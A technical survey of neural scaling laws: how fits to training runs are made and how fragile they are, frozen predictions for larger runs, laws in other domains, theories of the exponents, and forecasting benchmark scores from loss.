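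Li and colleagues' estimate of the best ratio at large budgets depended on which runs they kept. It was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. This is particularly worrying because a team that expects a certain ratio and trains all its models on one side of it could mistakenly conclude that the best ratio lies on that side.

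The fitted coefficients also depended on where the search for them started. On the recovered Hoffmann data, a search that started at the published coefficients ended almost exactly there, though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that starts from the original answer can therefore appear to confirm it because the search didn't go far enough to find a better one.

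When all models used the same learning rate, the fitted law also varied greatly with that rate, and it never matched the law fitted to models with individually tuned rates. Changing the error measure made less difference, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

Li and colleagues also tried Kaplan's formula, which combines the effects of size and data differently:

L(N, D) = (A_N/N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D/D)^α_D

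The survey's refit kept finding that the best amount of training data was a single data point, which is absurd. The survey attributes this partly to how little Kaplan and colleagues reported about their procedure. A simpler cause may be the formula, which the survey prints with model size (N) and dataset size (D) in the numerators instead of the denominators. If the code did the same, a fit in which loss falls as models and datasets grow would always favour putting all the compute into one of the two.

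These experiments measure how sensitive the fits are but can't show which fit is right, because Li and colleagues had no known correct answer to check them against. They compared the fits with the laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann instead. Their own dataset has few large models and only one training length for the 1-billion-parameter size, which may be why removing the largest models changed the result so much.

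### Near-equal fits

Better reporting and a more thorough search would have prevented the errors in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. Even with both, many different sets of coefficients may fit the same runs about equally well but give different predictions for larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei study this problem.

They begin with the fitting loss, which measures how badly a formula fits the runs and is separate from the language models' own loss, L. For n runs, the fitting loss is:

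F(θ) = (1/n) × Σ Huber(log L(N_i, D_i; θ) − log L_i)

θ stands for the five coefficients, L(N_i, D_i; θ) is the loss they predict for run i, and L_i is the loss the researchers measured. The Huber function treats errors below about 0.1% like squared errors and makes larger ones count only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit.

No formula gives the coefficients with the lowest fitting loss, so software has to search for them. It starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients until no small change reduces the loss further. Because the result can depend on the initial guess, the standard remedy is to start from many guesses and keep the result with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for E, α and β and six each for A and B. Even so, other coefficients may fit better than the best ones found, and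 the search doesn't show whether others fit almost as well.

Different sets of coefficients can fit the data almost equally well because a change in one can offset a change in another. Within the range of the data, a low E with slowly shrinking penalties can match a high E with quickly shrinking ones, and the two curves separate only beyond that range. The published and refitted Hoffmann coefficients show this pattern between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Statisticians call the existence of different, nearly equal fits the Rashomon effect.

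Mlodozeniec and Frei replace the downhill walk with branch and bound, a method that covers every combination of coefficients within chosen limits:

1. Set a wide range for each coefficient. Together, the ranges form a "box" of possible fits.
2. Rewrite the formula so that raising any coefficient never lowers the predicted loss of any run. For example, use e^−α in place of α, since a larger α lowers the prediction. The lowest and highest corners of the box then give the lowest and highest predictions of any fit inside it.
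3. Compare these predictions with the measured losses. If a box allows predictions from 2.40 to 2.50 for a run with a measured loss of 2.60, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 4%. Combining these unavoidable errors over all runs gives a minimum fitting loss for the box.
4. Discard the box if this minimum is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut the box in half and examine each half.
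5. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

This guarantees that no fit within the limits is better by more than the tolerance. A second search bounds the predictions for a larger model. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest predicted loss and discards any that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when the box with the highest prediction contains only near-optimal fits, allowing a small extra tolerance. A similar search, starting with the boxes that allow the lowest predicted loss, finds the lowest prediction.

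Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published datasets: 123 of Hoffmann's runs, 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3 report, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open research project. They ran the standard search on each dataset from 3,125 starting points. Then, among fits at least as good as the standard one, they looked for those that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. An extrapolation of 300 times is long but not unusual, since DeepMind extrapolated nearly 200 times from its largest fixed budget to Chinchilla.

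Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. When the standard fit is far from the minimum, many mediocre fits can match it, and a better search would rule them out. But even on the dataset with the 2% gap, where every fit that matched the standard one was within 2% of the minimum, the extremes differed at least 14-fold. Random variation among a hundred or so runs could easily account for a 2% difference in fitting loss, so the data give little reason to prefer one of these fits to another.

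Mlodozeniec and Frei didn't have enough computing power to run the second search for formulas with five coefficients, so they couldn't use it to show how much ambiguity remains at the minimum itself. They found the extreme fits with an ordinary local search instead, so the true ranges could be wider. Their only guaranteed range of predictions comes from an artificial dataset of ten points, designed so that several curves would fit it well. On that dataset, two fits within 1% of the minimum gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6, again at 300 times the range of the data. This proves that predictions can remain ambiguous even after a near-perfect search, but a dataset built to be ambiguous can't show how common the problem is.

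The ranges show the most extreme of the near-equal fits, so they are not confidence intervals. They also don't account for random variation between training runs. Each measured loss comes from a single run with one random seed, and a different seed would change the losses and therefore the set of near-equal fits.

### Reporting a fit

A sound report starts with the model size, number of training tokens and final loss of every run, including any that the researchers excluded and why. Other researchers can then repeat the fit without estimating the data from a chart. Li and colleagues offer a checklist for the rest. It covers how the researchers counted parameters and compute, how they set the learning rate, and whether they used losses from partway through training. It also covers the formula, error measure, software and its settings, and starting points used for the fit. The Hoffmann case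 shows that a report should also give coefficients with enough digits to reproduce the predictions.

Anyone who uses the law to extrapolate should also report how far the target lies beyond the data, how close the fit is to the best possible one, and the range of predictions at the target from all fits that match the data almost equally well. If a guaranteed range takes too much computing, a local search for the extreme fits is still more informative than a single curve.

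Li and colleagues also recommend training models with a wide range of tokens per parameter, searching for the coefficients from many starting points, and fitting fewer coefficients at a time where possible. They caution that no procedure guarantees a good fit. Most of the papers they surveyed did not meaningfully test their scaling laws, and those that did mostly compared the predictions with the results of larger models.

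## Predicting new training runs

When researchers fit a curve to finished runs, they can keep adjusting the formula until it matches. They can't do this if they fit the law to small models and commit to its prediction for a larger one before training it. This is the strongest test of a scaling law that a single team can run. The larger model usually shares its code, data and designers with the small ones, so a successful prediction is good evidence about the next model built to the same recipe but much weaker evidence about other recipes.

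### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known frozen prediction is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023. OpenAI took models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute and b is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

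Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI published the prediction together with the outcome, on a chart that gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method. Outsiders could not refit the curve or check how much other curves that fit almost as well would have differed when extrapolated that far. They also could not tell whether OpenAI had made other forecasts that failed.

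### Two tests from 2026

Particle physicists have since run a test with far more of the details in public. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, studied jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of high-energy collisions. They trained transformers to sort jets into 210 categories, treating each particle as a token, and fitted the Hoffmann formula to 136 results. The largest of these runs used 3 × 10^18 operations. They then trained five models with more compute and compared the losses:

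| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss, but the five measured losses differ by only about 3.5%. Guessing their average, 0.769, for all five models would have given an average error of 0.95%, compared with 0.26% for the law. The law did clearly better even though the guess was calculated from the measured losses.

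The factor of 113 also overstates how far the formula was extrapolated. Compute combines model size and data, and all five models processed the same 3 billion jets, only three times the most that any fitted run processed. The formula's data penalty therefore had the same new value for all five, about 0.74, which made up nearly all of the predicted loss. The five predictions differed only in the size penalty, which fell from about 0.05 to 0.02.

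The training loss also measured something different in the larger runs. The fitted runs never repeated a jet, so their training loss measured performance on new examples. The five larger runs went through the collection about 2.8 times, and Uslu and colleagues again used the training loss, which repetition can lower. However, the prediction held even though the larger runs used batches 32 times bigger (a batch is the set of examples a model processes between adjustments to its parameters).

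The law's estimate of the best model size remains untested. For the full collection, the estimate is at or below 100,000 parameters, which is smaller than any model in the study. The five new models were at least 160 times larger than that, so a correct prediction of their loss doesn't show that the estimate is right.

A frozen prediction can also concern the training settings. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, predicted the best learning rate and batch size for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. From 1,800 training runs they obtained these formulas:

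best learning rate = 0.834 × C^−0.139 × A^0.136

best batch size = 6.48 × D^0.518 × A^−0.084

C is training compute, D is the number of training tokens, and A is the share of experts in use. Halving that share lowers the best learning rate by about 9% and raises the best batch size by about 6%.

The team froze its predictions before training a model that had 12 billion parameters, twice as many as any in the fit, and used one expert in 64. It then trained the model with many combinations of settings. Two earlier formulas from other developers, used with their published coefficients, gave settings with losses 0.72% and 0.90% higher than the loss from the team's choice. When the team refitted those formulas to its own runs, the gaps shrank to 0.14% and 0.10%. Most of the advantage therefore came from fitting to runs with the same recipe rather than from the new term for the share of experts.

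Even the small remaining advantage is uncertain. Tian and colleagues count any settings within 0.1% of the lowest loss as near-optimal, and they tested a single target model without repeating the runs with different random seeds.

### Leaving out a middle size

Before this final test, Tian and colleagues checked their formulas with less compute. They left out each of their six model sizes in turn, refitted the formulas, and predicted the best settings for the missing size. The typical error was about 13% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Predicting the settings for the model with 158 million active parameters (those in use for a given token) was interpolation, because the six sizes ranged from 10 to 324 million.

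Leaving out the largest size is a harder test, for reasons that show up in the simplest fit, a straight line through the logarithms of size and loss. The standard error of its prediction is:

SE = σ × √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

Here σ is the random error of a single run, n is the number of fitted models, x_i are the logarithms of their sizes, x̄ is the mean of those logarithms, and x* is the logarithm of the size to predict. The error grows as x* moves away from x̄, and the error from fitting the wrong formula grows even faster. Suppose a team trains six models, doubling in size from 10 to 320 million parameters, and overlooks a slight bend in the true relation. The table gives the expected errors as multiples of those for the 40-million-parameter model.

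| Model to predict | Models in the fit | Random error | Error from the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | The other five | 1 | 1 |
| 320 million | The other five | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5.1 billion | All six | 3.4 | 12 |

A wrong formula can easily pass the first check, because the models on both sides constrain the curve. In discussing experimental design, Lourie and colleagues note that models near the middle of the size range have the least influence on the fitted line. Removing one therefore hardly changes the law.

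Leaving the largest finished model out of the fit is a weaker test than a frozen prediction, because the researchers may have seen that model's loss when they chose the formula, the error measure or the runs to exclude. The refitting experiments by Li and colleagues showed how much such choices matter.

### Tuning the small models

Frozen predictions are most useful when the fitted runs take little compute, but laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters have a reputation for being unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning of the settings researchers choose before each run, such as the learning rate. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of these settings, fitted a law to the best results, and compared its predictions with the results of well-tuned models of 67 to 268 million parameters.

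With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other improvements made a recognisable law more precise. For example, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%.

Small models need the longest search because fewer configurations work well for them. Among random configurations, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore give about a 28% chance of getting that close for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one, so a search this short will often make the smallest models look worse than they are. With 64 tries, the chance for the smaller model exceeds 99%, though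 fitting a good scaling law requires results much closer to the optimum than 0.1 bits.

A thorough search is feasible at this scale. If model size and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

This explanation makes the law hard to test. Lourie and colleagues treat the absence of a scaling law as a sign of bad tuning, a poor model or a programming fault, but a team that keeps tuning until a law appears could never find that there isn't one. Lourie and colleagues also have a check on tuning that doesn't involve the law. Close to the optimum, the losses from random configurations should follow a known statistical distribution. A researcher can use that distribution to decide when to stop tuning, and only then look at how loss changes with size.

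Even with careful tuning, small errors in a fitted scaling law grow as it is extrapolated. If the estimated exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted loss above the constant E is off by about 2% at ten times the fitted range and 7% at a thousand times. E is even harder to estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, and the curves agreed near the data but implied very different values of E.

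That uncertainty can reverse a practical conclusion. The team compared two positions for normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep training stable. Pre-norm puts them before each main block of computation, and post-norm puts them after. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. When the researchers let each design have its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm did better at larger sizes. When they assumed a common E, pre-norm stayed ahead. The small runs don't provide enough evidence to tell which assumption is right.

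### Other architectures and other data

Results from other kinds of models and data are partial replications, and some predate today's language models. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Much of the work used recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35.

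Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) is a state-space model, a newer design that also carries a running summary. From about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, its loss on text fell about as fast with compute as a strong transformer's. In 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI kept the transformer but trained it on images, video and mathematics, and found that loss followed a power law plus a constant in each case. The two results suggest that this pattern doesn't depend on using a transformer or human text. However, the Mamba experiments still used text, and Henighan's team included several people who had co-written the paper on Kaplan's scaling law.

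Data from board games is even less like web text. Andy Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex against themselves, without human examples, and could predict performance on larger boards from results on smaller ones. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human chess games, with a vocabulary of just 81 tokens. They used ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and 11 compute budgets. As with text, each budget had a best model size. The sizes that best predicted human moves were also close to the best at solving chess puzzles. But the models used the architecture of Qwen3, a standard language model, so they differed from text models mainly in their data.

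Scaling laws can be tested without neural networks by using tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). For *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students each train older methods, such as linear regression and random forests, on three of 18 datasets. They fitted error = aN^−b + c, where N is the number of training rows, and 77.7% of the 1,648 curves had an R² above 0.8, the study's standard for a good fit. That standard is easy to meet because each curve had three adjustable coefficients (a, b and c) and only seven points. Even so, lasso, a form of regression that pushes coefficients towards zero, met it for only 23.8% of its curves. With too little data, lasso set all its coefficients to zero and predicted the average for every row, so adding rows did not help at first.

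In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on artificial tables. Using more than 6,000 runs, they fitted scaling laws at lower compute and tested them at higher compute. The laws could extrapolate reliably when the fits included enough runs with relatively high compute, but a close fit was sometimes misleading. The law described only the best configuration at each level of compute, and a configuration that performs best on a few datasets is often partly lucky. On a dataset not used for selection, the selected configurations did worse than the curve suggested. This gap became negligible with 8 evaluation datasets for one measure of error and with 20 for another.

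Across these settings, the power-law form recurs far more often than the same exponent value. The table compares the exponents for model size (α) and data (β). It includes a second study of language models, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), which covers models of 14 to 600 million parameters.

| Setting | α | β | Cut in the data penalty from doubling the data |
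|---|---|---|---|
| Language, refit of Hoffmann's runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Language, Qin and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Particle jets | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4% |
| Tables, random forests (median) | none | 0.33 | 20% |
| Tables, linear models (median) | none | 0.83 | 44% |

These exponents imply different model sizes. With ten times the compute, the model should be 3.3 times larger according to the refit of Hoffmann's runs, 4 times larger according to Qin and colleagues' exponents, and only 1.6 times larger according to the jet exponents.

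Some of the differences come from measurement. The tabular studies measure error in different units from language-model loss, and jets are not comparable to tokens. The jet exponent also depends on the constant, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A constant of 0.2 would raise β to about 0.09. Ding's students followed the same instructions with the same random seed, but their exponents for the same method and dataset still varied by about 14% because they prepared the data differently. Neither that variation nor the uncertain constant comes close to explaining the gap between 0.06 and 0.44.

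Finding the same formula repeatedly is also weaker evidence of a law than it seems. Researchers choose the formula in advance, and with a free constant it can fit many smooth curves that fall quickly and then level off. Only predictions tested on held-out data can show whether the formula is a real law or just flexible enough to fit.

### Beating a simple baseline

Even a held-out prediction proves little if a cruder method would have done as well. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, provide a good case. The models in their study forecast series such as electricity demand, road traffic and weather without further training on them. The researchers divided each model's error by that of a naive method that repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. They fitted this ratio, R, with natural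 logarithms:

log R = 0.966 + 0.043 log H − 0.362 log T − 0.0018 log N log T + 0.022 (log T)²

H is the number of steps to forecast, T is the number of past values the model receives, and N is the model's size in millions of parameters.

To test the formula, the researchers removed all five models in the Toto 2.0 family, re-estimated the coefficients from the other 16 models, and predicted the errors of the five they had removed. The Toto 2.0 models range from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the largest is about five times the size of the largest of the other 16. Across five forecast lengths, the predicted errors differed from the measured errors by an average of 1.09% for inputs of 2,048 values and 1.50% for inputs of 4,096.

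The natural baseline is a flat line, which assumes that model size makes no difference. For inputs of 2,048 values, the formula above implies that the largest Toto model's error should be only about 9% lower than the smallest's. If the true curve had that shape, a flat line at its average would miss by about 3%. An error of 1.09% is better than that, but by much less than it would seem without the baseline.

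The law is less accurate for individual forecast lengths. Before averaging across lengths, its predictions missed by 11.53%, more than the entire gain the law predicts from making a model 600 times larger. Averaging reduces the error because misses in opposite directions cancel. A developer could use the law to judge whether larger models tend to be better, but not to predict how well a particular model will do at a particular forecast length.

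Holding out a whole family avoids the main weakness of a random split. But without Toto, the estimated effect of size relied on only seven models in three families. The researchers also re-estimated only the formula's coefficients without Toto, and its shape still came from an analysis that included that family.

### Theories of the exponent

A theory that derived the exponent from the data would support extrapolation in a way a good fit can't. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that a scaling law may summarise results without giving a complete causal mechanism. Researchers can test two proposed mechanisms by comparing their predictions with the fitted exponents.

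Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) derive the scaling exponents from the dimension of the data. An image contains thousands of numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways. If that smaller number is d, the images can be treated as points on a d-dimensional surface. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and approximate the right answer in each region with a linear function. The error of this approximation grows with the square of the region's width, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which gives α = 4/d. The exponent would be 0.2 for data with 20 dimensions and 0.1 for data with 40. D training examples are about D^(−1/d) apart, so the simplest version of the theory gives data the same exponent, β = α.

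Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that prediction relies on many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(1+α). A model learns the most common skills first and has room for a number n proportional to its size N. The remaining loss comes from the rarer skills, whose shares add up to a total proportional to n^−α, so loss falls with model size as N^−α.

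When data is limited, a model learns only the skills that appear often enough in the data. In D examples, the n-th skill comes up about D × n^−(1+α) times. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the number of skills a model can learn grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). This theory therefore predicts β = α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α.

| Setting | Measured β | Predicted from dimension (β = α) | Predicted from skills (β = α/(1+α)) |
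|---|---|---|---|
| Language, refit of Hoffmann's runs | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Language, Qin and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Particle jets | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The dimension theory agrees with Hoffmann's runs but not with either of the other two. The skills theory correctly predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size in jets, but its value is three times too large, and for language it gets the order of the two exponents wrong. Uncertainty in α doesn't explain either theory's errors. Qin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.37 for α, and their interval for β starts at 0.40. For jets, α could be as low as 0.14, but both predictions would still be above 0.12.

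Both theories assume that each example has a clear right answer, which may not be true of jets. Uslu and colleagues list ambiguous labels, random radiation and redundant examples among the possible causes of their small exponent for data. They favour another explanation, that a particle carries less information than a word, but they haven't tested it.

Both theories also imply that different architectures trained on the same data should have the same exponent, because the exponent comes from the data. Hestness and colleagues found that this was roughly true. Better architectures lowered the error but barely changed the exponent. But Joshua Batson and Yonatan Kahn, whose work Uslu and colleagues summarise, found that jet classifiers had different exponents on the same task, so the best classifier could change as the dataset grew.

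The comparison in the table only tests how the two exponents relate to each other. A stricter test would measure the dimension of the data, or the frequencies of the skills, before fitting a curve. Sharma and Kaplan did this with artificial tasks in which they controlled the dimension d, and the measured exponents were close to 4/d. This test is harder with natural language because its dimension has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on the method and on the network that represents the text.

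## Predicting task performance across model families

A developer who can predict a model's loss still doesn't know whether the model will multiply correctly or write a working program. Loss is an average over many tokens, and few of them depend on any one skill, so a model could go from failing at multiplication to mastering it with hardly any change in its loss. Forecasting task performance therefore takes two steps. A scaling law gives the loss for a given amount of compute, and a second curve gives the task score for that loss.

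### How errors pass from loss to score

Researchers often use a logistic curve for the second step:

S(L) = g + (c − g) × σ(k × (L₀ − L))

S is the predicted score at loss L, g is the score from guessing, c is the highest score the curve can reach, k is its steepness, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and c. For a four-option test with g = 25%, c = 100%, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0, the predicted score at a loss of 2.5 is 25.5%, and an error of 0.02 in the loss changes it by 0.1 percentage points. At a loss of 2.0, the same error changes the score by almost 4 points. The published and refitted versions of Hoffmann's law differ by 0.08 in their predicted loss for a trillion-parameter model. If that gap were centered on a loss of 2.0, the two predicted scores would be 70% and 55%.

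Errors in the curve relating loss to task performance can be much larger, because weak models provide little data on its upper part. An alternative curve with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 2.11 stays within about 0.3 points of the first curve at every loss above 2.3. At a loss of 1.8, the alternative predicts 49%, while the first curve predicts 91%. A team whose models all had losses above 2.3 could not tell which curve was right, even with a perfect forecast of the next model's loss.

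In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured only the error of the second step, from loss to score. They fitted logistic curves for 66 tasks to 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then tested the curves on new runs. They used each new model's true loss, so none of the error came from predicting loss. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. On MMLU, the error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score of the fitted runs.

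Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network to make the predictions, which cut the average error to 1.99 points. It used the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. On eight of ten groups of tasks, a version without any loss data did better than one with average losses, but the version with token-level losses beat both on all ten. Two models with the same average loss can have high losses on different tokens, which the average doesn't show. However, the network used task scores from the first fifth of each new run, so it can't make a forecast before training starts.

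### The 39% result

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a simple curve relates loss to task scores. They describe their work as a meta-analysis, but their best-known figure comes from a single study, in which Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of several sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for tasks whose scores closely followed this formula, where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted:

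y = a × e^(cx) + b

They found 18 such tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply. The researchers sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so other analysts might count somewhat differently.

The figure also measures how well a formula fits finished models, not how often forecasts succeed. It counts steep rises as irregular even though a logistic curve fits them better, which may make prediction look harder than it is. The 46 tasks share the same models, so any peculiarity of those models could affect many tasks at once.

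Changing the text used to measure loss altered some of the trends. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better with one measure of loss and the C4 models with the other. Switching texts changed only the models' losses, not their task scores. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so its models have lower losses on code.

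The observed trends also depended on how each study was done. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results on ten tasks with those from a later study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three tasks whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but rose cleanly in Magnusson's. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's data because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was visible in Gadre's data, which covered a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded one shared task because Gadre's test software had contained wrong answers for it.

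### Equal loss and similar capabilities

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) to study how loss on general text relates to loss on test answers. They found that this curve fitted most of them well:

L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses achievable on the text and on the test, and K and κ describe the curve relating loss on one to loss on the other. The researchers compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made little difference, and changing the model size or the optimiser settings made almost none.

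The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a transformer and Mamba is a state-space model.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
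| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on test answers differ by 0.74. Switching between Llama and Mamba on the same training text changes the loss on test answers by at most 0.16. So for models trained on the same data, equal loss on general text goes with similar test results, even across quite different architectures.

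This does not contradict the 39% result. Two models with the same loss can get the same score even if no simple curve links loss to score. Suppose every model with a loss of 3 scores 40% on a task and every model with a loss of 2.8 scores 35%. Equal losses then give equal scores, although the score gets worse as the loss improves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would also expect the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, because the models had different training data.

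The two studies also measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recorded the loss on the correct answer, whereas a benchmark score usually counts how often a model ranks the correct answer above the wrong ones. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve throughout. If a model assigns higher probability to all the options, its loss on the correct one falls, but its choice may stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues summarise the finding as equal capabilities at equal loss, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

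### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but larger ones did much better. Their examples included three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They called such abilities emergent and argued that no one could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 17% to 59% as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The score stays low for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, while partial credit for each correct digit would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing strict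 metrics.

Later work suggests that better metrics explain only part of the pattern. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed. On some tasks, models of the same size tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A study with one model per size could therefore show a sudden jump that is partly due to the random seed.

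A smoother metric also doesn't always help a developer predict when a model will solve whole problems. As the ARC-Challenge example shows, a steady fall in the model's loss on the correct answers is of limited use for this.

### Observational scaling laws

A jump can also appear because too few models lie between the weak and the strong ones. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. Training new models to fill the gaps would take a great deal of compute, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 existing models from 21 families.

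Compute is a poor common scale for such a mixture. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored 43.9% on MMLU, almost the same as Llama-2-7B, with about a seventieth of the training compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model, used 4.6 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B and scored only 30.9%. Ruan and colleagues therefore built a scale from the models' test scores:

1. Collect each model's scores on a set of standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
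2. Use principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to reduce the scores to a few common factors. One factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret them as general ability, reasoning and programming.
3. Check how the factors relate to compute in each family, using S = θ log C + ν. S is a model's position on a factor and C is its training compute, while θ and ν differ between families. For the first factor, this straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family that had comparable compute figures.
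4. Fit a logistic curve from the factors to the scores on a new task, using only the weaker models.
5. Calculate the factors for a stronger model from its benchmark scores, and use the curve to predict its score on the new task.

The main test used the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B to predict the performance of the other 30. Ruan and colleagues applied it to four tasks that Wei's team had called emergent. On two arithmetic tasks, many models below the compute limit already scored nearly perfectly, so they lowered the limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a mathematics benchmark from the factors. On all four tasks, smooth curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance well, with much smaller errors than curves based on compute.

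Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. However, many of the new models, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, were successors to models in the original data, so this mainly tested whether the same families would keep following the curves.

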